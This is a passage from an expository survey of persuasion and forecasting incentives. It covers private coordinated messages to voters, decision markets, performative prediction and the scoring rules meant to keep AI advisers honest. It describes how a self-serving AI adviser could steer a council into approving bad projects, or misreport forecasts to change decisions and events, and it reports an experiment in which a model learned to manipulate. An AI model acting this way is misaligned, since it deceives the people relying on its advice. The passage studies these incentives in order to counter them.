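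3. When the proposal is bad, the adviser can therefore send at most 3 × 3/7 = 9/7 "approve" messages on average.
4. Only two votes are needed, so sending a third "approve" message is a waste. If the adviser always sends exactly two or none, a bad proposal passes with probability (9/7)/2 = 9/14.
5. The overall approval rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.75.

To achieve this when the proposal is bad, the adviser tells one pair of members to approve, picking each of the three possible pairs with probability 3/14, and tells everyone to reject with the remaining probability of 5/14. Each member belongs to two pairs and so hears "approve" with probability 6/14, or 3/7, as required.

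The adviser has to coordinate the messages. If it draws each member's message independently, with the same 3/7 chance of "approve" for a bad proposal, approval falls to about 58%, below the rate with a public recommendation. Some "approve" messages then have no effect, either because only one member votes for the proposal or because all three do when two would be enough.

With the coordinated messages, each member votes correctly 70% of the time, but the committee is right only 55% of the time. It would do better by ignoring the adviser and rejecting every proposal. No member has a mistaken belief, given what they were told. The adviser arranges the members' errors so that whenever any member wrongly votes for a bad proposal, just enough members do so to pass it.

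The same count works for a group of n voters that needs k votes. As long as the result is below 1, approval reaches

0.3 × (1 + n/k).

In a large group with simple majority rule, n/k is close to 2, so approval approaches 90%. Under unanimity, n/k is 1 and private messages have no advantage over public ones.

The best pattern of messages depends on what the adviser gains from each additional supporter. *Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) studies an adviser who wants people to adopt a product, where each person's payoff is unaffected by what the others do. It finds the best policy both when each additional adopter is worth more to the adviser than the last and when each is worth less. In the three-person example, the adviser can send an average of 9/7 "approve" messages when the news is bad. If each adopter is worth more than the last, it should send them to all three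 people together, in effect a public message. If each is worth less, it should spread them out. If the adviser needs to win a majority vote, it should send them to exactly two people at a time, because two votes are enough.

### Voters who ask when their vote matters

Unlike buyers of a product, voters need to think about what other voters have heard. A vote changes the outcome only when it is pivotal, meaning that the proposal would be one vote short without it. A careful voter should therefore ask what would have to be true for its vote to be pivotal.

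The scheme that reaches 75% is not an equilibrium, because if the others follow their messages, a member does better to ignore its own. If the proposal is good, all three members hear "approve", and any two of their votes are enough to pass it. If the proposal is bad and passes, exactly two members heard "approve", and each of their votes is decisive. A member who hears "approve" can therefore infer that its vote matters only if the proposal is bad, and should vote against it. Kerman and colleagues connect this to what political scientists call the swing voter's curse, in which a partly informed voter is decisive only when it ought to vote against the option it favours.

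A public recommendation doesn't have this problem, because all members hear the same message and a member learns nothing more by imagining that its vote is decisive. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2023), in *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters*, also look for the best private messages that voters would still follow after this reasoning. They find that no voter is ever decisive under these messages unless the voting rule requires unanimity.

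The adviser can achieve this by securing one vote more than it needs, which replaces k with k + 1 in the formula. The extra vote eliminates the advantage of private messages when there are three voters, but reduces it very little in larger groups.

| Voters | Votes needed | Approval with public messages | With private messages, if voters act on their own beliefs | With private messages, if no voter is ever decisive |
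|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| 11 | 6 | 60% | 85% | 77% |
| 101 | 51 | 60% | 89% | 88% |
| 101 | 68 | 60% | 75% | 74% |

The result in the last column may not hold if voters occasionally vote against their messages by mistake. Voters follow their messages because no single vote changes the outcome, so they would lose nothing by voting the other way. In a group of 101 that needs 51 votes, the adviser arranges 101 votes for a good proposal but only 52 for a bad one. When the proposal is bad, one mistake among those 52 makes each of the remaining votes for it decisive. When the proposal is good, this would take 50 mistakes. A voter who allowed for mistakes would therefore again have a reason to vote against the proposal.

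*Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (Wang, 2015) finds that when voters consider that their vote matters only if it decides the outcome, private persuasion never benefits the adviser more than public persuasion and may benefit it less. But in Wang's model, each voter privately sees the result of a separate test, so the adviser cannot coordinate the messages voters receive. An adviser that can write a different message for each voter and knows what it has told the others is closer to the one in Kerman and colleagues' model. AI systems that talk to many people separately could easily work this way if one operator controls them all.

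An adviser can also exploit differences among voters. *Pivotal Persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) models a vote in which supporting the adviser's option has a personal downside that is larger for some voters than for others. Private messages raise the chance that the option passes, and the voters with the smallest downside are the most likely to support it when it is the wrong choice. But the adviser cannot make approval certain if no voter, deciding alone, would have approved the option without persuasion.

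### Public messages and the voting rule

If all the adviser's messages are public, the adviser can't tell voters different things, but it can still win over different majorities on different occasions. Alonso and Câmara show this with an example that can be applied to three councillors from three districts. A road scheme will benefit exactly one district, and each is equally likely to be the one. That district gains 1.1 and each of the others loses 1. Without further information, every councillor expects a loss on average and votes against the road. If the councillors knew which district would benefit, the two from the other districts would vote the road down.

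The adviser commissions a study that publicly identifies one district that will not benefit. If the study rules out district C, the councillors for A and B each see an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they expect to gain 0.05 and vote in favour. Whichever district the study rules out, the other two form a majority, so the road is always approved. Each district loses 0.3 on average, even though the study is truthful and every councillor votes sensibly.

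Alonso and Câmara prove that when a proposal needs k of n votes, with k < n, at most k − 1 voters can gain from the adviser's influence. If k voters gained, the adviser could get a few more bad proposals approved and still keep their support. Under simple majority rule, most voters therefore gain nothing on average, and they may lose. Under unanimity, nobody loses on average, because the adviser has to convince every voter every time.

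An adviser can make voters worse off even if they would all agree once they knew the truth. Suppose a project might succeed, fail mildly or fail badly, and the councillors differ only in how much they mind each kind of failure. One study result might make success more likely but leave a serious risk of the worst failure, while another might rule out the worst failure but make success less likely. Different councillors will accept the project after each result, and the adviser can use this temporary disagreement to build a majority for the project in both cases.

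A stricter voting rule makes such majorities harder to find and forces the adviser to provide better evidence. Alonso and Câmara show that if voters rank the possible outcomes in the same order, and a majority would reject the proposal without further evidence, a majority does at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority. If the voters would also agree once they knew the truth, unanimity is at least as good for every voter as any other rule. When their interests differ more, a strict rule can block proposals that most of them would want.

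The voters could instead promise to reject anything without a full study, but the promise would fail if a very good though incomplete study arrived, because a majority would want to approve. A voting rule is easier to write down and enforce. The model assumes that voters have no information of their own, so it leaves out any effect the rule has on how well a group combines what its members know.

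In *Modes of Persuasion Toward Unanimous Consent*, Bardhi and Guo study an adviser who needs unanimous approval from voters with different standards. If each voter's evidence can depend on how the proposal would affect all the voters, the adviser leaves the most demanding voters indifferent, while the more lenient ones gain. If each voter's evidence can depend only on how the proposal would affect that voter, the adviser relies on some voters to approve without information and informs others fully or partly.

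### How much a user can learn from a self-serving AI adviser

The council gains nothing in the single-project example, but an adviser on several related questions may leave the user better informed. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) calculates how much better informed. In its model, an AI system knows the answers to n yes-or-no questions. The user wants to guess as many as possible correctly, and the AI wants the user to guess "yes" as often as possible. The AI commits to a policy that the user knows. For example, the questions could be whether each of n projects is good, and the AI could want as many as possible approved.

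If the questions are independent, the user gains nothing, because the AI can apply the policy from the single-project example to each question separately and the user learns nothing about one question from a message about another.

If the answers are related, the user can gain, but only up to a limit. The limit follows from giving each question one point if the user's guess is right and one point if the guess is "yes". The total is at most two points when the true answer is "yes" and exactly one when it is "no". On average, the number of right guesses plus the number of "yes" guesses therefore cannot exceed n plus the expected number of true "yes" answers, so every extra "yes" guess that the AI wins lowers the maximum number of right guesses.

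The other part of the proof sets a minimum on how many "yes" guesses the AI can win. The AI can always draw a false set of answers at random from the prior and show it beside the real set without saying which is which. The user then thinks each set is equally likely to be real and can guess "yes" wherever either set has a "yes". The AI's best policy wins at least as many "yes" guesses as this simple one. Yachbes and Tardos combine the two parts to show that the user's expected number of right guesses is at most halfway between what it would be without advice and a perfect score. A user without advice can get at least half the answers right, so the AI can improve the user's score by a factor of at most 3/2.

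Nobody yet knows whether any case reaches that limit. In Yachbes and Tardos's example with six questions, the expected number of right guesses rises from 3.1 to 3.9, an improvement of about 26%. But the AI would do just as well by staying silent. Before any message, five of the six answers are exactly 50% likely to be "yes", and in the model the user guesses "yes" in a tie, so a silent AI wins five "yes" guesses, the most that any policy can win on average. The user gets the full gain only if the AI picks, from the policies that suit it equally well, the one that helps the user most.

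The 3/2 bound limits how much a user can gain when the AI pursues its own aims, but the user may gain nothing, even under the policy that helps the user most among those that are best for the AI. The possible gain is also small when the answers are only weakly related. If every combination of answers is at least 90% as likely as it would be if the answers were independent, the user gains at most 0.1 correct guesses per question. A user who reasons correctly is guaranteed to do at least as well as without advice only if they know the AI's policy.

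### Can an AI system commit?

Kamenica and Gentzkow give several cases in which human advisers come close to commitment. US law requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Medical researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it. A school can adopt a coarse grading scale that hides differences between students. In each case, a law, a registry or a published rule limits what the adviser can do after seeing the result. The adviser can even be free to conceal results, as long as it cannot fake them and the decision maker knows which test it ran, because a sceptical decision maker will treat silence as bad news.

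A trained AI model arguably belongs on this list. Developers fix the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, before a user asks a question. With the same weights, settings and prompt, the model has the same probability of producing each answer. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes a language model this way, as a rule that assigns a probability to each message given the facts. A council can also inspect the model in a way that it cannot inspect a human adviser's judgement, by giving it hundreds of invented projects of known quality and counting how many of the bad ones it recommends. If the model cannot tell the invented projects from real ones, and nobody alters it afterwards, the count shows the council what policy the model follows.

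The case against starts from Hasani Balyani and colleagues' point that a language model writes its advice after seeing the facts. Its weights fix how it responds to a given prompt, but an operator can rewrite the prompt after seeing the facts, or ask for several answers and pass on only the most favourable. Suppose a model recommends a bad project with probability 3/7 each time someone asks. If the operator generates ten independent answers, the chance that at least one recommends the project is above 99%. The weights have not changed, but the council now receives a recommendation for almost every project.

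Ordinary training also gives a model little reason to adopt the policy that a committed adviser would choose. A committed adviser declines to recommend some bad projects because its recommendations would otherwise lose their value. In Cheng and You's training method, one model learns to persuade another whose weights stay fixed. The listening model can be sceptical of a particular argument, but it does not learn from the persuader's record over many cases. The persuader can therefore recommend too often without losing the listener's trust. Its policy is fixed once training ends, but that policy may be far less honest than the one a committed adviser would choose.

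*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that a language model commits in advance. The paper's persuader instead describes its own honesty within the message. In one example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance that the seller is lying. The buyer can then apply Bayes' rule as if this were a known policy. In tests on language models whose prior beliefs and interests the persuader knew, DeepSeek-V3.1 won acceptance 98% of the time with this method, compared with 58% for a simple appeal.

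An adviser can state a policy without being bound by it. If the adviser tells the council that it recommends only three in seven bad projects but in fact recommends them all, a council that believes it will approve every project and be right 30% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an adviser gains at least as much under commitment as under any other form of communication with a rational decision maker. The 60% approval rate is therefore the most that any adviser in the example can achieve, whether or not it can commit, as long as the council reasons correctly. This limit does not hold for a council that takes an unenforced promise at face value.

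The wording of advice can weaken the protection too. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to the standard model: language that shifts the decision maker's prior without giving it evidence. Suppose an upbeat description makes the council think that 40% of projects are good when only 30% are. The adviser can then recommend two thirds of the bad projects instead of three sevenths. Approval rises to about 77% and the council is right only 53% of the time, even if it knows the recommendation policy exactly and updates by Bayes' rule.

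Whether an AI adviser can commit therefore depends less on its weights than on who controls its instructions, who chooses among its answers, and whether the decision maker can check the result. A track record can help, but only slowly. If the adviser recommends five in seven of the bad projects instead of the three in seven it announced, the share of good projects among those it recommends falls from 50% to 37.5%. The council would need to see the outcomes of about 64 recommended projects before that difference reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. A council that rarely makes such decisions cannot wait that long, so it would have to test the adviser on invented projects and ensure that the operator runs the same model, with the same instructions, on real projects.

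## The view that paying for accuracy itself rewards influence

An adviser paid for accuracy can have a reason to persuade even if it has no other stake in the outcome, because near-certain events are easier to forecast well. Its report may change which option the decision maker picks or how likely the event is.

### Nobody scores the rejected options

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which forecast what would happen under each option. A company choosing between solar and wind energy, for example, would open one market on whether solar would make a profit if chosen and another on whether wind would. It would then pick the option with the better forecast and cancel all trades in the other market, because nobody would learn how the rejected option would have turned out.

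Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this arrangement can reward dishonesty. Hudson retells their example in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). A single adviser forecasts two options, and the decision maker picks the one with the higher reported chance of success. The adviser knows that the first option has a 50% chance of success and the second has a 25% chance. The decision maker scores the adviser by the logarithmic rule, using natural logarithms. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

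1. If the adviser is honest, the decision maker picks the first option. The adviser's expected score is 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5, or about −0.69.
2. If the adviser claims that the first option has only a 20% chance and is honest about the second, the decision maker picks the second. The expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or about −0.56.

The lie improves the adviser's score and halves the decision maker's chance of success. It won't show up in the adviser's track record, because the false forecast was about an option nobody tried.

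Other scoring rules have the same problem. Any strictly proper rule that treats success and failure alike gives an honest adviser a higher average score the further the probability of success is from 50%. The adviser therefore favours the option with the most predictable outcome. If every option is more likely than not to succeed, this is also the best option, and the adviser's motive does no harm. The risk to the group is greatest when every option will probably fail, because the most predictable option is then the worst.

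Othman and Sandholm show that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that doesn't favour any outcome over another, can guarantee both that the decision maker picks its best option and that the adviser is honest about it. Their result applies to a single adviser and a decision maker that always picks the option with the best forecast. The decision maker can avoid this problem by choosing partly at random or by paying more for good outcomes. Hudson's solution is to score several advisers against one another.

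In a market, advisers earn money by improving on the previous forecast, so they also want the decision maker to choose the option whose forecast they can improve most. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with the solar and wind markets. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last adviser to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If it says so, the company picks wind, and the adviser earns nothing because it has not improved the wind forecast. If it also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which the adviser believes is the worse option. Under a quadratic payment with b = 100, the adviser then expects to earn 100 × (1/3)², or about 11, for correcting the solar forecast.

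### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can also alter the event it describes. If people hear a forecast of high inflation, for example, they may buy goods early and push prices up. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shift in the data that follows the use of a predictive model.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask whether accuracy payments still reward honesty in this setting. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the adviser believes once the forecast is public. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports a probability r, the actual probability of a run becomes

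r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is accurate once published. The table also shows the AI's expected earnings under the quadratic payment with b = 100.

| Forecast of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 92.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 91.0 |
| 60% | 60% | 76.0 |
| 90% | 90% | 91.0 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 94.6 |

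The AI does best by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly false, and it destroys a bank that would have had a 90% chance of avoiding a run if the AI had honestly reported 10%.

A fixed point, meaning a forecast that equals the probability it leads to, always exists if that probability changes smoothly with the forecast, but a decision rule can make it jump. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. Any forecast above 50% then leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast can be correct.

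Even when there is a fixed point, an adviser rarely does best by reporting it. Suppose the probability moves by α points for each point the forecast moves. Starting from a fixed point p, a small increase in the forecast changes the expected quadratic payment at the rate

b × α × (2p − 1).

A small error barely lowers the adviser's expected score, but the gain from making the event more predictable is proportional to the size of the change in the forecast. The gain per unit of change is zero only if the forecast has no influence or if p is exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for smooth, strictly proper scoring rules. If the link between forecast and probability is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the adviser's best report has zero probability of being a fixed point, excluding forecasts of complete certainty.

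The error has a limit, however. Oesterheld and colleagues' bound for the quadratic rule implies that, with two outcomes, the best report differs from the resulting probability by at most α times the report's distance from 50%. Suppose α is 0.2 and the fixed point is 80%. The adviser does best to report 90%, which raises the actual probability to 82%. The error is eight points, the most the bound allows, since the report is 40 points from 50% and 0.2 times 40 is eight.

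Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using randomly generated links between forecast and result. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. That is about the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. In these toy cases the adviser knows exactly how much influence it has, so the results show how far an ideal score-maximiser would go, not how inaccurate real forecasts are.

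With only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the decision maker likes if the forecast's influence has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules in which the penalty for an error grows exponentially with the probability of one of the outcomes. These rules penalize errors very unevenly. To keep the error within one point when α can be as high as 0.5, the penalty for a small mistake near a probability of 2/3 has to be about 4,000 times as large as for the same mistake near 1/2. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance, and they expect a model trained on one to forecast poorly where the penalties are small. If there are several fixed points, the adviser will still prefer one at the end of the range. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

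Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the number of cases with distancing and the number without. In the Covid-19 example, both questions have a correct answer because the forecast affects cases only through the policy. But Hudson points out that this brings back the first problem, since the adviser can lie about one policy to get the other chosen. The options also need to be specific. If a professor asks only which restaurant to choose for lunch, the adviser can predict a disappointing meal, and the professor may then order something cheap and be disappointed.

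### What it costs to keep one adviser honest

A decision maker with a single adviser can remove the motive, but every known method has a price.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proposes that the decision maker choose at random, giving every option some chance, and divide the adviser's score by the chance of the option chosen. If an option with a 5% chance is chosen, for example, the adviser's score on it is multiplied by 20. On average, the adviser therefore receives the sum of its scores on all the options, as if the decision maker would try every one. In Othman and Sandholm's example, honesty has an expected score of −1.26 under this rule, and the lie has −1.48. The adviser can still influence the choice, but doing so doesn't raise its expected score.

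Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make honesty strictly best for every option only if every option has some chance of being selected. If the decision maker will never select an option, two advisers who disagree only about that option must receive the same payment for the same report. At least one of them therefore loses nothing by misreporting.

The less likely the decision maker is to choose a bad option, the more it may have to pay when it does. Suppose it could owe up to 100 on any option before scaling and has a budget of 1,000. It must then give each option at least a 10% chance of being chosen. With two options, it can pick the better one 90% of the time, but with ten it has to give them all an equal chance.

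*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts the method to ordinary trading. A contract on an option with a 5% chance of being selected pays $20 instead of $1 if the decision maker selects that option and it succeeds. Traders pay for their contracts in advance, so they can't lose more than they paid, but most contracts on options unlikely to be selected will be worthless.

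The larger obstacle is that people may not act on the draw. A manager choosing between two software developers would sometimes have to hire the one expected to be slower, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior". An adviser who expects the manager to ignore the draw again has a motive to persuade rather than predict. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that a model trained this way would need a lot of data to learn from options that are rarely chosen.

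**Paying for good results.** *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a decision maker who always follows the adviser's recommendation. The adviser receives or buys shares in the project, which pay out in proportion to the decision maker's utility, meaning how good the outcome is for the decision maker. Owning shares makes the adviser want the best option to be chosen. If the price rises with each additional share, the number of shares the adviser buys also shows how well it expects that option to do.

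When the only outcomes are success and failure, one such scheme is the quadratic payment plus a bonus of b for success. An honest adviser then expects b(1 + q²) from an option that succeeds with probability q. If b is 100, the adviser expects 125 from the 50% option and about 106 from the 25% option, and so now prefers the better one. A bonus of only 10 would be too small, because the adviser would expect 80 from the better option and about 84 from the worse one.

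Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, this method can reward honesty about the expected utility of the recommended option but not about the probability of any particular outcome. Suppose the best option has ten equally likely outcomes and another option is certain to end in one bad outcome. An adviser paid anything extra for forecasting the exact outcome would have some reason to recommend the bad option, because its outcome is easier to predict.

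Hudson objects that decision makers often can't specify their utility, and that the method may fail if the outcome changes what they value or their ability to report it honestly. The first problem is less serious because the decision maker only has to grade the outcome that happens. The second is harder to avoid, because an adviser that can influence the grading has a reason to recommend whatever will get a good grade.

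**Auditing the forecast.** *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit that is more likely to catch larger misreports. If the adviser also receives a proper score, no audit penalty makes it fully honest, except at special values such as 50%. In the earlier example, the adviser reported 90% when the fixed point was 80%. Chan's formula gives a report of about 84% if the expected audit penalty for a misreport is as large as the quadratic score's own penalty, and 80.6% if it is ten times as large.

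Chan proposes paying a flat fee and relying on the audit alone. The adviser then has nothing to gain from influence and does best by avoiding any misreport. But the auditor must be able to recognise a misreport, and Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one. It is also unclear how to penalise an algorithm. An audit of an AI adviser would have to affect its training or continued use.

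In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) suppose that the decision maker has private evidence, such as a test result. The decision maker asks advisers to forecast that result and pays them according to how close they come. Because the evidence already exists, no forecast can change it, and the decision maker can always pick the best option.

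Suppose the test is right two thirds of the time and an adviser believes that a project has a 2/3 chance of success. The adviser should forecast a 5/9 chance of a favourable test result (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). A decision maker that knows the test's reliability can work back from 5/9 to 2/3. In a simulation with three learning advisers, the decision maker eventually chose as well as if it had seen all their evidence.

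The evidence must be related to the option's quality but otherwise independent of what the advisers know, and the advisers must not learn the result. If the decision maker has no evidence, it can use one adviser's evidence to score the others, but then the advisers must not collude. An imprecise test also weakens the incentive. In this example, an adviser that misstates the project's chances by ten points misstates the test result by only 3.3 points, so under a quadratic rule the expected penalty is one ninth of what it would be if the project forecast were scored directly. Even a small outside stake could then make lying worthwhile.

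In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) analyse an earlier proposal called a counterfactual oracle. After the system answers a question, a random draw decides whether people read the answer. The system is rewarded for a correct answer only if nobody reads it, so it can't earn a reward by using the answer to influence events. This works for forecasts such as stock prices, but the system is rewarded for predicting what will happen if nobody sees the forecast. If publishing the forecast would itself cause a bank run, the forecast people read won't mention the bank run.

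### Does training create the motive?

These arguments assume an adviser that chooses its report to maximise its expected score. The main objection is that ordinary training does not produce such an adviser. Developers usually train a model by gradient descent, which calculates how small changes to the model's weights would improve its score and then makes those changes. The outcome is already in the training data, so the calculation treats it as fixed. A forecast about last year's bank run can't affect whether the run happened, so training doesn't reward the model for influence.

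Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can hold even if a forecaster learns from events it has affected. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow, retrains the model to match that frequency, and repeats the process. Each round of training treats the observed frequency as given, and under suitable conditions the forecasts settle at a fixed point. In the bank example, they settle at 10% if the first forecast is below 60% and at 90% if it is above 60%. The final forecast is honest, and the model did not choose it for its score. But a first forecast of 70% would still lead to a probable bank run, even though the model had no motive to cause one.

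Hudson accepts that developers may never intentionally train a model on its influence and lists four ways in which the behaviour could arise anyway.

The first is search. A system might consider several possible forecasts, predict what would happen if it reported each one, and choose the one with the highest expected score. Developers could build this in, or a model could learn to do it. The bank-run argument would then apply directly if the system's predictions included the effect of its own report.

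The second is selection by some process other than gradient descent, such as a company that keeps whichever forecaster has the best record. The strength of this pressure depends on what the forecaster can influence. In the 80% example, reporting 90% raises the expected payment only from 84 to 84.6. Payments vary so much by chance that a company would need about 17,000 scored forecasts per adviser before the difference reached two standard errors. An adviser gains more by steering a decision. Under the same quadratic rule, getting the 25% option chosen instead of the 50% one raises the expected payment from 75 to 81.25, and about 50 decisions are enough to show the difference. Selection is therefore a more serious concern for advisers who compare options than for those whose forecasts slightly shift an event.

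The third is generalisation, or how a model behaves in situations unlike its training. A model trained only on past events might learn to report what it expects, or it might learn to do whatever scores best. Both produce the same forecasts when the events are already over, so we can't tell from the training data which one the model has learned. They lead to different forecasts once people start to act on them. The second possibility is hard to rule out, but the argument gives no reason to think it is more likely than the first.

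Hudson's fourth route is that developers may build powerful models by some method other than gradient-based updating. This is the most speculative of the four because it depends on methods that may never come into use.

The objection is also weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. If a developer rewards live forecasts based on their eventual scores, training reinforces any forecast that scored well, including one that did so by changing the event. This method still uses gradients, but it can reward a forecast's effect on the world without calculating that effect.

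In one experiment, Hudson deliberately trained a small model in a way that rewarded influence. The model forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker, and the gradient ran through each forecast's effect on the choice. The model became more accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, but its accuracy across all eight fell after an early improvement. The decision maker's results stopped improving sooner, and at a lower level, than when Hudson scored forecasts against one another. In a second experiment, Hudson took a model that had already learned to manipulate and stopped the gradient from running through the decision maker's choice. The manipulation decreased, though more slowly than when two different forecasts from the same model competed. Because Hudson built the incentive into the training, these results don't show how often it would arise by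 accident.

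## The view that payments can outweigh the adviser's stake

An AI adviser whose training never rewarded influence may still have an outside stake in the decision. The most direct response is to pay so much for accuracy that lying is no longer worthwhile. The decision maker can then take forecasts at face value, without a second adviser or any knowledge of the evidence behind them. But it must observe the outcome whichever option it chooses, and it needs some idea of how much the adviser stands to gain.

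### Cancelling a known stake

If the decision maker knows the adviser's stake exactly, Boutilier's compensation rule removes the motive to persuade. The rule deducts an amount equal to what the adviser gains from the decision, so only a proper score remains.

In the approval example, with b at 100, an adviser who believes the probability is 40% expects a payment of 76 for reporting honestly and 75 for reporting 50%. If approval is worth 4 to the adviser, the lie brings 79 in total. Under the compensation rule, the council deducts 4 from the payment whenever it approves, so the lie brings only 75 and honesty is better.

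Boutilier proves that a payment makes honesty optimal for an adviser with a known stake only if it has this form. The council doesn't have to reveal its threshold in advance, because it can announce the score and promise to deduct whatever the adviser gains from its decision.

The adviser must also be willing to take part. An honest adviser who puts the probability at 50% receives a total of 75. If approval were worth 90 to the adviser, it might prefer to say nothing and hope the council approves anyway. A flat fee of 15, paid regardless of what it reports, would remove that temptation. Boutilier therefore advises decision makers to look for experts whose interests match their own, whose stakes are comparatively small, or whom they can require to give a forecast. With several interested experts, the cost of keeping them all in a market appears to grow in proportion to their number.

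### When the estimate of the stake is wrong

If the council misjudges the stake by an amount e, the deduction leaves e uncancelled, and the adviser behaves as if e were its whole stake. By the formula for the approval example, it misreports every belief within √(e/b) of the threshold on one side. With b at 100, an error of 1 leads it to misreport beliefs within ten percentage points of the threshold on that side. If the council has underestimated the stake, the adviser exaggerates beliefs just below the threshold. If the council has overestimated it, approval costs the adviser money, so it understates beliefs just above the threshold.

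Boutilier's general bounds apply when the decision maker knows each option's value to the adviser only to within a range of width δ. The adviser can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, because the decision maker might undervalue one option by δ and overvalue another by δ. If the decision maker always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint, the limit falls to δ. For a yes-or-no event and a quadratic payment scaled by b, the reported probability can therefore differ from the adviser's true belief by at most √(2δ/b) in the first case and √(δ/b) in the second.

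A misreport harms the decision maker only if it changes the choice. Boutilier bounds the loss by multiplying the largest misreport by the rate at which the wrong option becomes worse than the right one as beliefs move away from the threshold. Suppose the council gains $1 million if the project succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails. Each point below the 50% threshold then adds $20,000 to the expected loss from approving, so if the largest misreport is ten points, the expected loss is at most $200,000.

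If all beliefs are equally likely, the average loss is much smaller, because most beliefs lie outside the window and many of those inside it are close to the threshold. The average is $1 million × e/b, or $10,000 when e is 1 and b is 100. Quadrupling b only halves the window, but it cuts the average loss to a quarter. This is a good argument for imperfect payments, which can prevent most of the damage even if many small lies remain.

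The council can also save money by making the penalty steep near the threshold and mild elsewhere. As Boutilier points out, a lie that leaves the forecast on the same side of the threshold doesn't affect the decision.

### How much manipulation a budget leaves

Wüthrich and colleagues prove that if the decision maker knows only an upper limit on the advisers' combined stakes, no finite budget can rule out manipulation, because a very small lie barely reduces an adviser's expected payment.

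Boutilier suggested that a council could restore honesty by choosing partly at random, with the chance of approval increasing gradually as the forecast rose. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, proves that this cannot work if the council does not know the adviser's stake. If the same two stakes are possible at every forecast, however close the stakes are to each other, a council that asks only for the forecast can make honesty exactly optimal only by ignoring the forecast when it chooses. This holds even if the council can randomise and has an unlimited budget.

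The useful question is therefore how much manipulation remains. Wüthrich and colleagues measure it by the distortion, the gap between the actual decision and the one the decision maker would have made if it had known the advisers' true beliefs. Leaving out constant factors, they prove that when stakes are small, any mechanism has a worst-case distortion of at least

(total stakes / budget) × sensitivity.

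Sensitivity measures how strongly the decision responds to beliefs. To calculate it, Wüthrich and colleagues change the advisers' beliefs one at a time, in random order, and add up how far the decision moves. They square this total and divide it by the number of advisers, the size of the changes and a logarithmic factor. The sensitivity is the highest value this calculation can give.

A yes-or-no threshold has no finite sensitivity, because a tiny change in belief can reverse the decision. If the decision jumps by an amount d, some beliefs lead to a distortion of at least d/16, however large the budget and however small the stakes. This is a worst case, and these beliefs may lie very close to the threshold, where the choice hardly matters.

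To derive the formula in the flood barrier example, suppose the city's spending rises by ℓ as the average forecast of its n experts goes from 0 to 1. The city divides its budget B equally among the experts, so each receives a quadratic payment with b = B/n.

1. If one expert's forecast rises from 0 to 1, spending rises by ℓ/n. An expert who gains c for every dollar spent therefore gains cℓ/n.
2. The expert does best to overstate its forecast by that gain divided by 2b, which is cℓ/(2B).
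3. If the experts' stakes add up to C, the average overstatement is Cℓ/(2Bn). The city's spending rises by ℓ times as much, or

(C/B) × ℓ²/(2n).

Doubling the slope ℓ quadruples the distortion, because a more responsive city gives each expert more reason to exaggerate and also reacts more to the exaggeration. If the total stake stays the same, doubling the number of experts halves the distortion.

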